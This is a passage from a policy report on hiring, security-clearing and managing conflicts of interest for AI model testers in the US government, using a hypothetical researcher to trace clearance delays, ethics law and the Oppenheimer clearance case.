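A long wait does less harm to a permanent team, where a cleared tester can stay for years, than when an agency suddenly needs someone who understands a particular system or when a candidate has other offers. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, suggests testing agencies on whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, she said that many candidates take other jobs before the government is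 ready for them. About 11,000 technologists have told her organisation they would like to work in government, so a lack of interest does not seem to be the main problem. The Performance Accountability Council concedes that many qualified people have given up on government jobs because of the vetting.

### Five ways into a government team

The clearance is only part of the delay, because the agency also has to hire the person. In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI examined the legal routes for bringing in AI experts at short notice and found that even the quicker ones routinely take three to six months.

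| Route | Who is eligible | Time to start | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Applicants for ordinary staff jobs where the government has declared a shortage or critical need | Typically months | Federal pay ceilings |
| Schedule A | Outside specialists, including company staff | Three to six months | The employer cannot share the cost of the salary |
| Expert or consultant | Outside specialists, including company staff | Three to six months | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
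| Intergovernmental Personnel Act loan | Staff of universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profit organisations | Three to six months | Staff of for-profit companies are excluded |
| Contractor | Employees of a firm with a suitable government contract | Quick under an existing contract, slow if the agency needs a new one | They cannot take decisions reserved for officials |

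Direct hire lets an agency skip the usual ranking of candidates, and Schedule A lets it fill certain posts without the normal competition. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an employer lend someone to the government, and the two can split the salary.

Suppose that Mira, the invented applicant with a Brazilian husband, still works for her AI company when a government cyber team asks for her. She cannot come on loan because her employer is a for-profit company, though a researcher with the same skills at Stanford or RAND could. As a consultant, she could advise on a new kind of attack but could not run the weekly tests that the team's own staff run, and the team probably needs help with those. Under Schedule A she could run them, but she would earn a government salary. As a contractor she could keep her present pay, provided that her company or another firm already had a contract that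 covered the work. Each route also has its own ethics rules, which matter a great deal to someone who owns company shares.

If the agency waits until it has hired Mira before starting her clearance, three to six months of hiring and about five months of vetting will take eight to eleven months in total. If it does both at once, she might start in five or six. The institute recommends running suitability reviews alongside other steps, which is one of the few ways to save months without losing information about the applicant. It also wants Congress to create a hiring authority for AI security specialists in a crisis, or to open the loan scheme to companies, with safeguards against undue influence.

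Fixing small mistakes in applications also saves time. Investigators sent back 2.9% of applications in the spring of 2026, often because a form was incomplete or fingerprints were missing, and each rejection caused an average delay of 12.5 days.

### Starting work before the investigation ends

The quickest common method is a preliminary determination, which lets people start work after a few early checks while the full investigation continues. Officials review the applicant's form for problems, compare fingerprints and search the records most likely to reveal a concern. In the spring of 2026 this took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs, less than a sixth of the time for a full Top Secret case. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of new workers can start this way, though only about half of agencies had sent it data.

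A preliminary determination lets someone start a job, but it does not necessarily give them access to classified information. For that they need an interim clearance, which grants access provisionally. The government publishes no average time for contractors' interim clearances, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers.

An interim clearance mainly postpones interviews, such as those with the applicant's former managers and neighbours. An early record check could not have revealed what Bruce Ivins's psychiatrist knew, for example. An interim decision also relies heavily on a form that the applicant fills in. Glenn Shriver, a CIA applicant who was being paid by China, left his Chinese contacts off the form.

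Suppose an agency hires 60 testers and gives them interim clearances after 24 days instead of waiting 148. It gains 124 days from each tester, or about 20 years of work in total. If one applicant in 10,000 is a spy and the full investigation would catch half of the spies, the chance is roughly one in 330 that a spy gets four months of access that waiting for the full investigation would have prevented. Most managers would accept that risk for a tester who only types questions into a model. They should be much more reluctant if the tester could copy the model's weights or read reports that identify American informants, because a spy could steal the weights or reports in an afternoon.

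The sensible compromise is to limit new hires' access according to what the government has learned about them so far. A new cyber tester could spend her first months attacking models with unclassified tools and join the work that draws on intelligence once her background investigation is complete. CAISI's job notices suggest this would be difficult, because the cyber post required immediate access to classified intelligence.

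Interim clearances also help some people more than others. An official can quickly approve an applicant who has always lived in Ohio, has no foreign relatives and has never used drugs. Mira's form lists a Brazilian husband and three cannabis sweets, so a cautious official would probably make her wait for the full investigation. A team that used interim clearances to grow quickly would tend to hire people whose backgrounds are easy to check, and they are not always the people who know most about AI.

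### The January 2025 order

The boldest recent use of interim access came on 20 January 2025, when President Trump, on his first day back in office, ordered that staff on a list from the White House counsel immediately receive interim Top Secret clearances, with access to SCI, for up to six months. An interim clearance normally depends on security officials finding nothing worrying in their initial checks, but here the president himself granted access to the people the counsel had named. He could do this because the clearance system rests largely on presidential orders.

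Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* points out that a new president cannot leave important posts empty for six or seven months. The writer worked in American intelligence for nearly 30 years, and his own first clearance took about six months.

But six months was too short for the vetting system at the time. The access ran out after 181 days, around 20 July, while the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took 206 days on average. An aide who submitted every form on the first day could easily have reached the deadline without a decision. White House cases may move faster than most, but a time limit shorter than the usual wait puts officials under pressure to extend the access or hurry the investigation.

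The case of Natalie Harp, one of Trump's closest aides, shows another way the arrangement can fail. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of an MS Now report, she worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal vetting process and several times declined to begin it. She handed in the forms after colleagues raised concerns and Trump intervened, and she has since received a clearance. She may have been among the people who got interim access in January 2025. It is also unclear what secrets she could see after the six months ended.

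Nothing in the report suggests that Harp misused any information. Adjudicators eventually found no reason to refuse her clearance, but that does not justify the government's long delay in reviewing her case.

If officials postpone an investigation, they accept a risk for a while, then learn more about it as interviews and records come in. They can withdraw access if a serious problem appears. If the applicant never submits the forms, no one investigates, and officials know as little after a year as on the first day. The Newswire article describes this as "choosing not to determine what that risk might be". The two situations can look identical from outside, since in both a person without a full clearance is handling secrets.

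An agency that hires AI testers could require a complete form before granting any interim access, end that access automatically on a fixed date, and require a named senior official to sign any extension. If the date allows for how long investigations actually take, honest recruits will rarely need an extension. Somebody outside the recruit's team should keep the list of people with interim access, because a manager who has waited months for a specialist will not want to send her home when her access expires.

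Speed caused a different problem at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Trump set up on the same day as the interim clearances. Its staff went into agencies' computer systems within weeks. In a lawsuit brought by New York and other states, Treasury officials declared that they had mistakenly given one DOGE engineer, Marko Elez, permission to change records in a payments database when he should only have been able to read them. They found no sign that he had changed anything. They later disclosed that he had emailed a spreadsheet containing personal information to officials at another agency without encrypting it or getting the required approval.

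A completed background investigation would not have prevented the wrong setting in the database. The Treasury made its mistake when deciding what a new arrival could do, which is a separate decision from whether to trust him. An AI testing team could make the same mistake if it gave every recruit full control of a model because nobody had time to set up narrower accounts. Even a fully vetted recruit can delete or leak something by accident.

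### Accepting another agency's clearance

A hiring agency can save months by accepting another agency's earlier vetting decision, a practice called reciprocity. The Performance Accountability Council reports that transferring a vetted worker between organisations within the Pentagon takes up to two days. GAO found the data on reciprocity unreliable, so there are no dependable figures for the rest of the government.

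An agency that accepts another agency's clearance does not review the file itself. This usually adds little risk, since every agency now uses the same thirteen guidelines and continuous vetting should pick up new arrests or debts. But if the first investigation was poor, every later agency ends up relying on it, as the Americans did when they accepted Britain's assurance about Klaus Fuchs. The accepting agency should at least find out what the first agency checked and whether it granted the clearance with an exception.

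Reciprocity does little to bring in new experts from AI companies, because it works only for people who already have clearances. It would be more useful for moving a cleared specialist from Livermore to CAISI in a crisis. Agencies first have to know that such people exist, so the Institute for Law & AI recommends that each agency list its AI specialists and their clearances.

Companies can also look for cleared people. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an arrangement between Anthropic and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, in which cleared AI specialists help evaluate and protect commercial models.

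### Letting computers review the file

An automated service called eVetting already decides cases with no problems or only minor ones by applying fixed rules. It covers Secret clearances and, since 2026, moderate-risk jobs that involve public trust but no secrets. People in these public trust jobs start work more than 20 days sooner, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Top Secret applicants benefit only if human adjudicators spend the time they save on harder cases like theirs.

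When a computer clears a file that looks clean, no official judges it. This is usually a small loss, because an adjudicator who found no debts, arrests or foreign ties would almost certainly have approved the applicant too, even a spy who had been careful to have none. But an experienced adjudicator might notice something odd, such as referees who all describe the applicant in the same words. Agencies could test how much this matters by sending a random sample of the cleared files to human adjudicators and counting how often they disagree with the computer.

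DCSA also wants to use AI earlier in the process. Mark Nehmer, one of its technology chiefs, told a conference in June 2026 that AI could cut parts of vetting from "months to hours", according to Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. He did not name the systems, but said they make many small decisions and assemble the evidence before a human analyst reaches the conclusion. He expects new rules that push the Pentagon to buy more from commercial firms to lead to about 43,000 clearance requests a year, which gives the agency a strong reason to automate.

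This arrangement keeps a person in charge, but the analyst sees only what the software selects. If the software has matched Mira to someone else's bankruptcy, or filtered out a friend's remark as unimportant, the analyst may not be able to tell. The safeguard is weaker still if managers expect the analyst to get through 50 files a day. Using software to fetch records and spot missing signatures is fairly safe because errors are easy to see and correct, but using it to select which facts matter requires much closer checking.

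For now, old computer systems limit what DCSA can automate. The Pentagon expected to finish its new vetting system in 2019, but it is now due in 2027. GAO reports that by the end of fiscal year 2024 the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on keeping the old ones running, and that it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. The wider vetting reform, which depends on the new system, has slipped from 2026 to 2028.

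### Changing the drug rules

The Institute for Law & AI proposes shorter look-back periods for drug use and more waivers. These changes would affect who gets a clearance more than how long it takes. A candidate who used cannabis eight months ago would still need a full investigation, but she would be more likely to pass.

The government could also speed up vetting somewhat by announcing that occasional use more than six months before applying did not matter. A computer could then decide many such cases, and candidates would know in advance whether it was worth applying. Officials would lose a small piece of evidence about how an applicant treats rules she disagrees with, but they would keep the more useful evidence of whether she tells the truth about her use.

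### Clearing experts before a crisis

All these methods start once the government knows it needs somebody, but a reserve would start earlier. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national AI reserve corps of experts from companies, universities and non-profits, who would get their clearances in advance, return to their normal jobs and train together regularly. In a crisis, the government would call them up for short periods as special government employees, who serve at most 130 days in a year, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The institute suggests that the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST could host the corps.

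A reserve keeps every check, since investigators can take their usual five months before an emergency. It also adds less risk than its size suggests, because reservists have no need to know classified information, and so no access to it, until they are called up. The government would have to pay for investigations of people it might never use and keep all of them in continuous vetting. It would also have to justify the clearances legally. Under President Clinton's 1995 order on clearances, an agency should clear people only for a need that it can demonstrate and foresee, so officials would have to argue that an AI emergency is foreseeable enough.

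In June 2026 President Trump took a first step towards such a body. In NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI in the national security agencies, he gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to "establishing" the reserve, but the memorandum required OPM only to begin work on it by the deadline.

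No announcement of a reserve was widely reported in the weeks after the deadline, although OPM may have begun work that it has not made public. Trump did not specify how many experts the reserve should have, whether they would get clearances in advance, who would pay them or whether their employers would have to release them. Without advance clearances, each expert would still face months of vetting after being called. Small Wars Journal calls the idea "novel and untested" and lists clearance times among its practical problems.

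Tech Force, a related programme, gives some idea of how fast OPM can hire. OPM launched it in December 2025 to bring 1,000 engineers into federal agencies. Ten had started by May 2026 and about 60 by June. By mid-November the number was about 500, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM missed its goal by half but still hired several hundred people in a few months once it had a hiring process in place. However, these are mostly general software engineers in full-time jobs, and a reserve would need far fewer people, who are much harder to recruit.

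The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends adding a part-time Tech Force Reserve and a new hiring authority for highly qualified AI experts to this programme. Building on the programme would save OPM from creating a second system for recruiting and paying people. It would not by itself speed up clearances, so the government would still have to sponsor reservists well before it needed them.

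Even a well-run reserve could fail in a crisis if employers won't release their staff. Suppose that criminals steal the weights of a leading model and use it to attack hospitals. The best-informed reservists would be employees of the company that had lost the model, and the company would want them to stay and work out what the thieves had taken. The Institute for Law & AI warns that employers may resist lending staff in a crisis for this reason. A reserve therefore needs several people from different organisations for each important skill, and an agreement with every employer, signed in advance, about who can leave and for how long.

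## What happens when the researcher comes from a company the government must judge?

After a company has released a researcher and officials have cleared her, the government still has to decide which models she may test. Her clearance only means that officials trust her to keep secrets, and she could do that perfectly while still going easy on a company whose shares she owns. Mira's shares are the main problem for an ethics official, though they hardly matter to a clearance adjudicator.

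### The criminal bar

The basic rule, section 208 of the federal criminal code (*Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, 2009), makes it a crime for a government employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. Giving advice, making a recommendation and investigating all count as taking part, so a tester can break the law without deciding anything about a model. Prosecutors do not have to show that the employee was biased.

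The interests of others can also count as hers, including those of her husband, her minor children, any organisation that employs her, and any organisation she is negotiating with about a job.

Ethics officials learn about these interests mainly from disclosure forms. CAISI's testers file theirs soon after they start and again every year, but the forms are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. If a form shows a conflict, the employee can sell the asset (divestment), stay out of the matter (recusal) or ask for a waiver.

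Suppose Mira takes a year's unpaid leave from her job at an AI company to join a government testing team at a salary of $160,000. She owns company shares worth $150,000 and has unvested stock units worth $400,000. A quarter of those units will become hers every three months as long as the company still employs her.

### Testing her own company's model

The team's first job is to test an unreleased model from Mira's company. If she finds that it can help an amateur make a nerve agent, the company may have to delay the launch. A 10% fall in the share price would cost her $55,000, about a third of her government salary. She must recuse herself, so she cannot design or run the tests, interpret the results or advise the colleagues who do.

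To remove the conflict under section 208, she would have to resign, sell her shares and give up the $400,000. Selling her shares would not be enough because she cannot sell units that have not vested. The company also still employs her while she is on leave, so its financial interests would count as hers even if she owned no shares.

Even then, she would face a separate impartiality rule. For a year after leaving an employer, an official should normally stay out of matters to which that employer is a party if a reasonable person would doubt her fairness. The agency can authorise her to take part if its need for her outweighs that doubt. Without that permission, the rule would apply throughout a one-year appointment.

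When Mira is recused from judging her company's model, the team loses the person who knows it best. She can still do useful work, such as building software that puts thousands of questions to a model and records its answers, or teaching colleagues how attackers get round safeguards. She can also test models that don't compete with her company's. But her colleagues should not ask her, even informally, where her company's safeguards are weak.

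### Testing a rival's model

Next, a rival company submits a model. Mira owns no part of the rival, but her own company might gain if the model does badly. According to the official guide *18 U.S.C. § 208*, an employee has a disqualifying interest only if there is a close causal link between the government matter and the effect on her finances.

The federal ethics regulations give a similar example from medicine. An adviser reviews a new cancer drug while owning shares in the maker of the only similar drug on the market. He has a conflict of interest, because approval would cut that company's sales.

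Mira's case depends on how the test results will be used. If a bad result could keep the rival's model off the market and send its customers to her company, she is in much the same position as the adviser. If the team is taking routine measurements that will not affect the launch, the link between her work and her company's business is much weaker, and she can probably take part. She should get an ethics official's answer in writing before she starts.

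| Mira's situation | Her company's model | A rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| On leave, with units still vesting | Barred without a waiver | Barred without a waiver if the result would directly affect her company |
| Resigned, with no shares or units left | Needs permission in the first year | Allowed |
| On leave, with a waiver | Allowed within the waiver's terms | Allowed within the waiver's terms |

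Whether a government can staff a testing team with people on leave from AI companies depends largely on whether they may test competitors' models. A team of ten might have two testers from each of the five leading companies. Eight would be available for each test if testers had to avoid only their own company's models, but nobody would be available if they also had to avoid competitors' models.

Section 208 also does not cover what Mira learns. She may spend weeks finding the flaws in a rival's unreleased model and return to her own company a few months later. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for her to reveal the rival's secrets, but she cannot forget what she saw. Companies submit their models voluntarily, so the rival could reasonably refuse to submit its model unless the team keeps her away from it.

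### What a waiver would permit

The official responsible for Mira's appointment can waive the ban, but Mira must first describe the matter and fully disclose her interest. Before she starts, the U.S. Code also requires the official to state in writing that her interest is not large enough to seem likely to compromise her work.

It is hard to see how an official could honestly write that about a researcher testing her own company's model when she stands to receive stock worth two and a half times her salary. A waiver would be easier to justify for a routine test of a rival's model, or if it only let her explain how her company trained its model while other people ran the tests and wrote the report. A waiver makes her participation lawful but does not remove her financial incentive, so someone without shares should check her work.

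The public can ask for a copy of a waiver, but the agency may withhold anything exempt under freedom-of-information law, including classified information. An outsider might therefore learn that a tester of secret systems had a waiver but not what it covered. Agencies may also leave ordinary requests unanswered. Campaign Legal Center (2025), a watchdog group, asked ten agencies for ethics documents on 117 officials, including waivers and financial disclosures, and reported that most of its requests got no response.

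### What special government employees are spared

In 1962, Congress created the category of special government employee for temporary appointees who serve at most 130 days a year. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Special Government Employees*, Congress wanted outside experts to advise the government without giving up their private careers. These employees may accept outside pay for their government work, which would be a crime for a regular employee, and they are exempt from the usual limits on outside income.

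Special government employees are not exempt from section 208. If Mira served as one for three weeks, she would still have to stay out of a test of her company's model. A more generous waiver requires an official only to certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict, but it covers only members of official advisory committees. Mira could use it if she sat on a committee that recommended testing methods, but probably not if she ran the tests.

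Conflicts of interest are a problem for the reserve corps that the Institute for Law & AI proposes, whose members would be special government employees. A reservist called up to examine a stolen model from her own company would need an ordinary waiver, and the agency might have only a day or two to write it. If she sold her shares to resolve the conflict, she also could not get the certificate that lets regular employees postpone the capital gains tax on such sales.

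### The Tech Force and unvested stock

Tech Force, the federal programme for hiring engineers, recruits some of its members from companies that give them one or two years of unpaid leave. They become full-time officials but do not have to sell their stock, OPM director Scott Kupor told reporters at the launch (Defense One, 2025). Section 209 of the criminal code forbids regular government employees to take outside pay for their government work. If stock units that vested during government service counted as such pay, both the engineer and the company would be committing a crime.

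In March 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* that vesting of this kind is generally lawful, because the engineer earned the stock units before joining the government and the company is only keeping to a schedule it had already set. The opinion binds the whole executive branch. Kupor (2026) welcomed it in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, arguing that almost everyone the programme wanted would have such stock and that making them forfeit it "would be unworkable".

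The office warned companies against using stock to reward government service. It advised them to make any discretionary stock awards before nominating people for Tech Force, and to treat employees on leave for government work the same as those on leave for other jobs. Letting only those in government keep their health insurance, for example, could be a problem.

The opinion would help Mira keep her units, but it would not let her test her company's model. OPM had asked the lawyers to assume that Tech Force members would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their own company. The lawyers were also considering engineers from a large public company with many lines of business, who worked on separate technology projects and did not make policy. They did not consider start-ups or executives' pay. A researcher whose employer's main product is the model under test is in a very different position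 from those engineers.

According to Fortune (2026), Kupor also promised that OPM would not let people from private companies make purchasing decisions. That limit makes sense for engineers who modernise government software, but a model tester can help or harm a company without buying anything from it.

According to OPM, the programme's partners include xAI, the company behind the Grok models. The partners nominate employees for government service and help members find private jobs afterwards. That job help could create new conflicts, because a member who starts negotiating for a job at xAI has to stop working on matters that affect the company.

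The programme's director, Scott Kupor, has also faced a complaint. In *OPM IG Complaint re Scott Kupor financial conflict of interest* (2026), the ethics watchdog CREW pointed out that Kupor had held stock in Robinhood, a Tech Force partner, and had reported selling some in June. CREW wants OPM's inspector general to investigate. The complaint is an allegation and is not evidence that he broke the law.

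### Technology executives in the Army

Detachment 201 brings in much more senior people for much less time. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, an adviser at Thinking Machines Lab. Three more joined a year later. They advise senior officers on subjects such as AI, drones and munitions supply, and must serve at least 112 hours a year, about 14 working days.

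At the start, the Army promised to try to prevent conflicts of interest involving the companies the officers still worked for, according to Breaking Defense (2025). By June 2026, a spokesman was calling recusal "mandatory" in any matter that affected the officers' financial interests. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reports that the officers must also disclose their finances and take annual ethics training, and that lawyers review each assignment.

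The sums are much larger than Mira's. The Next Web puts Sankar's reported stock and options at more than $200 million and one of Palantir's Army contracts at $823 million. The Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group, has urged the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments break conflict-of-interest law.

Recusal works best for decisions about a particular company. An officer from a software firm must stay out of decisions about renewing that firm's contract. But section 208 does not cover broad policy that affects many kinds of business, so the same officer could probably advise the Army to buy more commercial software in general, even though his firm would likely benefit. Legal review of each assignment could catch some of these cases, but outsiders would have to see the assignments to know whether it does.

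### Britain's approach

British civil servants must declare shareholdings that they could use their position to benefit, and follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them. Britain has no close equivalent of section 208, so managers have more influence over how strict the rules are in practice. A company researcher on secondment to UK AISI would raise the same difficulty as Mira, because they would normally still be employed by the company.

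When the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce that became UK AISI in 2023, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models the taskforce would examine. A requirement this strict is easier to impose on a wealthy chairman who will stay for years than on an engineer coming for six months.

### From government to the AI companies

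Officials also leave government for AI companies. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on emerging technology for much of 2025, announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures. He spent the time in between at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, according to *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026).

In August 2025 Anthropic announced an advisory council that included a former deputy director of the CIA, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency and two former heads of the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. The members' tasks include helping the company find government uses for its technology, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Anthropic Forms Advisory Council*.

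American law does not generally forbid officials from leaving to join a company they have judged. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, known as section 207, mainly limits former officials' contact with the government on behalf of someone else. If Mira tests a rival's model and later joins the rival, she may never try to influence the government about that test. If she only supervised the team that tested it during her last year in government, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency on any subject for a year after they leave.

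These bans do not stop Mira from advising her new colleagues in private. She could join the company the day after leaving the government and help it write a letter disputing her own test results, as long as somebody else sent it and she didn't reveal protected information. The permanent ban covers only matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract or a test of one company's model, so an official who worked on national AI policy could usually discuss that policy with the government on a company's behalf once any one-year ban had ended.

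Most model testers fall outside the one-year ban because it depends largely on pay. In 2025 it applied to basic salaries of about $195,230 or more. The CAISI research post advertised in December 2025 paid at most $195,200, about $30 below the threshold.

The bigger worry may be what people do before they leave government. A tester who hopes to work for a company might judge its model leniently long before she contacts its recruiters. Section 208 applies only once she is negotiating for a job or has an arrangement for one. British rules go further for senior civil servants, who may need approval for new jobs for up to two years after leaving. The government can attach conditions, such as a waiting period, but has few ways to punish people who ignore them.

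### Should the rules be looser?

The argument for looser rules is that government has too few AI experts. The Institute for Law & AI notes that few people will want to sell their stock for a short appointment. It also warns that limits on contacting the government could interfere with their work long afterwards. An expert who spent three weeks on an emergency could be unable to speak to the government about it on her company's behalf for the rest of her career.

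The Justice Department's lawyers traced this concern to President Kennedy, who warned in 1961 that ethics rules could create "wholly unnecessary obstacles" to recruiting good people. A strict rule can also make government testing worse if it leaves the work to people who do not understand the models.

Critics reply that special treatment for experts has spread to people with much more power. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury proposed a bill to tighten the rules for special government employees. In *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*, Warren and Stansbury (2025) estimate that there are about 40,000 such employees and that 97% of them sit on advisory committees. The other 1,200 or so have included Elon Musk and some of his colleagues at the Department of Government Efficiency. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, counted at least a dozen other people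 with potentially major conflicts of interest whom the Trump administration had placed in high-level jobs as special government employees.

The critics are right that agencies should not use a category meant for occasional advisers to fill powerful jobs. But their examples are a poor guide to how the government should treat a technical expert who works there for a month and makes no decisions. Congress could keep the lighter rules for such experts and deny them to anyone who runs a programme or controls spending.

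Recruiting from outside AI companies would avoid some conflicts of interest. A university researcher who owns no shares in AI companies could test any company's model. But a company may fund her laboratory or give it free computing time, and she may want to work there later. She may also never have worked on a frontier model.

Companies could also let departing staff receive their stock early and sell it before joining the government. The Office of Legal Counsel once approved such an arrangement because the company had made similar ones for former employees who needed to comply with accounting rules or divide property in a divorce. It has refused to approve stock options and severance payments that companies gave at their own discretion, since these could be disguised pay for government work. An AI company would therefore need a standing policy for anyone who has a legal reason to sell.

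With a policy like that, Mira could resign without losing $400,000. She could test rivals' models at once and her former employer's after a year. Few companies would want to pay for this, because early vesting removes a reason for her to come back. But if the government wants people to spend several years testing models, arranging a clean break would be much safer than relying on repeated waivers.

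In an emergency there would be no time for that. If criminals had stolen her company's model, Mira might be one of the few people who understood it. The government could write a narrow waiver that let her explain how the model worked and suggest what to look for. People with no stake in the company would decide how dangerous the model was and whether the company was to blame.

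## Can vetting be turned against people for their opinions?

Ethics officials can keep Mira away from a model because of her shares, and adjudicators can refuse her a clearance because of cannabis, but no rule lets them punish her for disagreeing with the government's AI policy. However, officials have so much discretion over clearances that they could disguise such a punishment as caution, and people on secret projects cannot do their jobs without access. The best-documented example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, whose advice against the hydrogen bomb was one reason he lost his clearance in 1954.

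### Why the Army cleared Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer's brother, wife and former girlfriend had all belonged to the Communist Party, and he had given money to causes through it. Army security officers opposed clearing him to run Los Alamos. In July 1943 General Groves overruled them in a written order to clear him "irrespective of the information which you have", because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project".

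A month later Oppenheimer gave the officers a better reason to worry. He told them that George Eltenton, an engineer with contacts at the Soviet consulate, was looking for information about the bomb project, and that a go-between had approached three people. He would not name the go-between until Groves ordered him to, months later. It was Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley. Oppenheimer later said that he was the only person Chevalier had approached and that he had refused Chevalier at once. He called the rest of his earlier account "a cock-and-bull story".

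The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the bomb programme from the Army, reviewed this file in 1947 and let him keep his clearance.

### Conduct and advice in the charges

In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, an AEC advisory committee that Oppenheimer chaired recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead anyway. Four years later William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and in December 1953 the AEC sent him a letter of charges.

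Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his conduct: his communist friends and relatives, his donations, and the false story about Chevalier. The last charge concerned his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The AEC alleged that he had opposed it on moral, technical and political grounds, kept opposing it after Truman decided to develop it, and talked other scientists out of working on it.

A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. All three found that Oppenheimer was loyal and unusually discreet with secrets. Two of them, Gordon Gray and Thomas Morgan, still voted against him, for four reasons. They thought he had shown a serious disregard for security rules, was susceptible to influence, and had been less than candid in his testimony. They also found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing" to cast doubt on his future work for the government.

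That last reason is hard to defend as a security judgment. The board found that Oppenheimer had not urged scientists to stay away from the project, but the majority faulted him for not showing the enthusiasm that might have encouraged them to join. Gray and Morgan also thought that a government adviser's recommendations should reflect a genuine conviction that the country needed the strongest possible offensive weapons, a standard an adviser could meet only by holding a particular opinion.

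Ward Evans, a chemist, dissented. He pointed out that the AEC had known nearly all the damaging facts when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and that Oppenheimer was less of a risk by 1954. He saw no evidence that Oppenheimer had hindered the hydrogen bomb, and predicted that the decision would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country".

The AEC's commissioners voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer clearance on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract expired. The majority no longer cited his views on the hydrogen bomb as a reason and said he had been entitled to them. Its official grounds were his associations and what it called fundamental defects in his character.

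A modern adjudicator would treat lying to security officers about possible espionage as very serious. But Oppenheimer's lie was 11 years old, and the AEC had already cleared him despite it in 1947. The main changes since then were in his advice and the number of powerful people it had angered, including the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss.

The hearing was also unfair. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and reported on them to Strauss. Board members spent a week reading the FBI's files with the AEC's lawyer before the hearing began. Oppenheimer's lead lawyer had no clearance and sometimes had to leave the room.

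In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the AEC's process was flawed and broke the agency's own regulations.

### What protects a clearance holder today

Oppenheimer received written charges and a hearing, but those alone do not make a decision fair. The case of William Greene, an aeronautics engineer, led to stronger protection. He lost his clearance, and then his job, partly on the word of informants he never got to question. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 1959, and Eisenhower issued Executive Order 10865 the following year.

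In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised the current rules for revoking access. Under the 1960 order, which covers employees of contractors, an agency must provide a written statement of reasons and a chance to respond, appear in person and cross-examine hostile witnesses before it finally revokes access. President Clinton's 1995 order on clearances, which also covers government employees, has similar procedures, including an appeal to a panel of at least three people, most of them from outside the security field. For access to SCI, a separate policy guarantees written notice, the right to a lawyer, a chance to respond and an appeal.

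If officials proposed to revoke Mira's clearance because of her husband's family, they would normally have to tell her the reason. She could then show that her father-in-law had retired from teaching and had never worked for the state's weapons laboratories. However, officials only have to give as much explanation as national security permits, and an agency head can withhold a procedure altogether by certifying that providing it would harm national security.

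Applicants can also lose a job without receiving a formal refusal. Dored Shiba had a tentative offer from the US immigration service for a job that required a clearance. His investigation stalled after officials identified serious issues, and after a year the agency withdrew the offer. He claimed this was retaliation for earlier discrimination complaints, but a federal appeals court refused in 2026 to examine the agency's reasons, according to National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*.

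### What *Egan* decided

The court relied on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. That decision was narrower than people often suggest, and did not put all clearance decisions beyond judicial review.

Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval facility after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record. He challenged his dismissal before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The Supreme Court held that the board could review the dismissal but not the substance of the clearance decision. A clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, and the justices thought an outside body without the relevant expertise could not reasonably second-guess it.

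The board could still check whether the Navy had refused the clearance, whether the job required one and whether Egan had received the procedures due to him. Congress could give the board wider powers. Because the case concerned the board's powers under a statute, the justices did not decide whether a court could hear a claim that officials had violated the Constitution.

Lower courts generally refuse to reconsider the security judgment itself but may examine how officials reached it.

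| Case | What the person challenged | Could the court consider it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Greenberg* (1993) | Vetting questions that allegedly violated privacy and the right against self-incrimination | Yes |
| *Rattigan* (2012) | A security review that colleagues allegedly started by knowingly giving false information | Yes |
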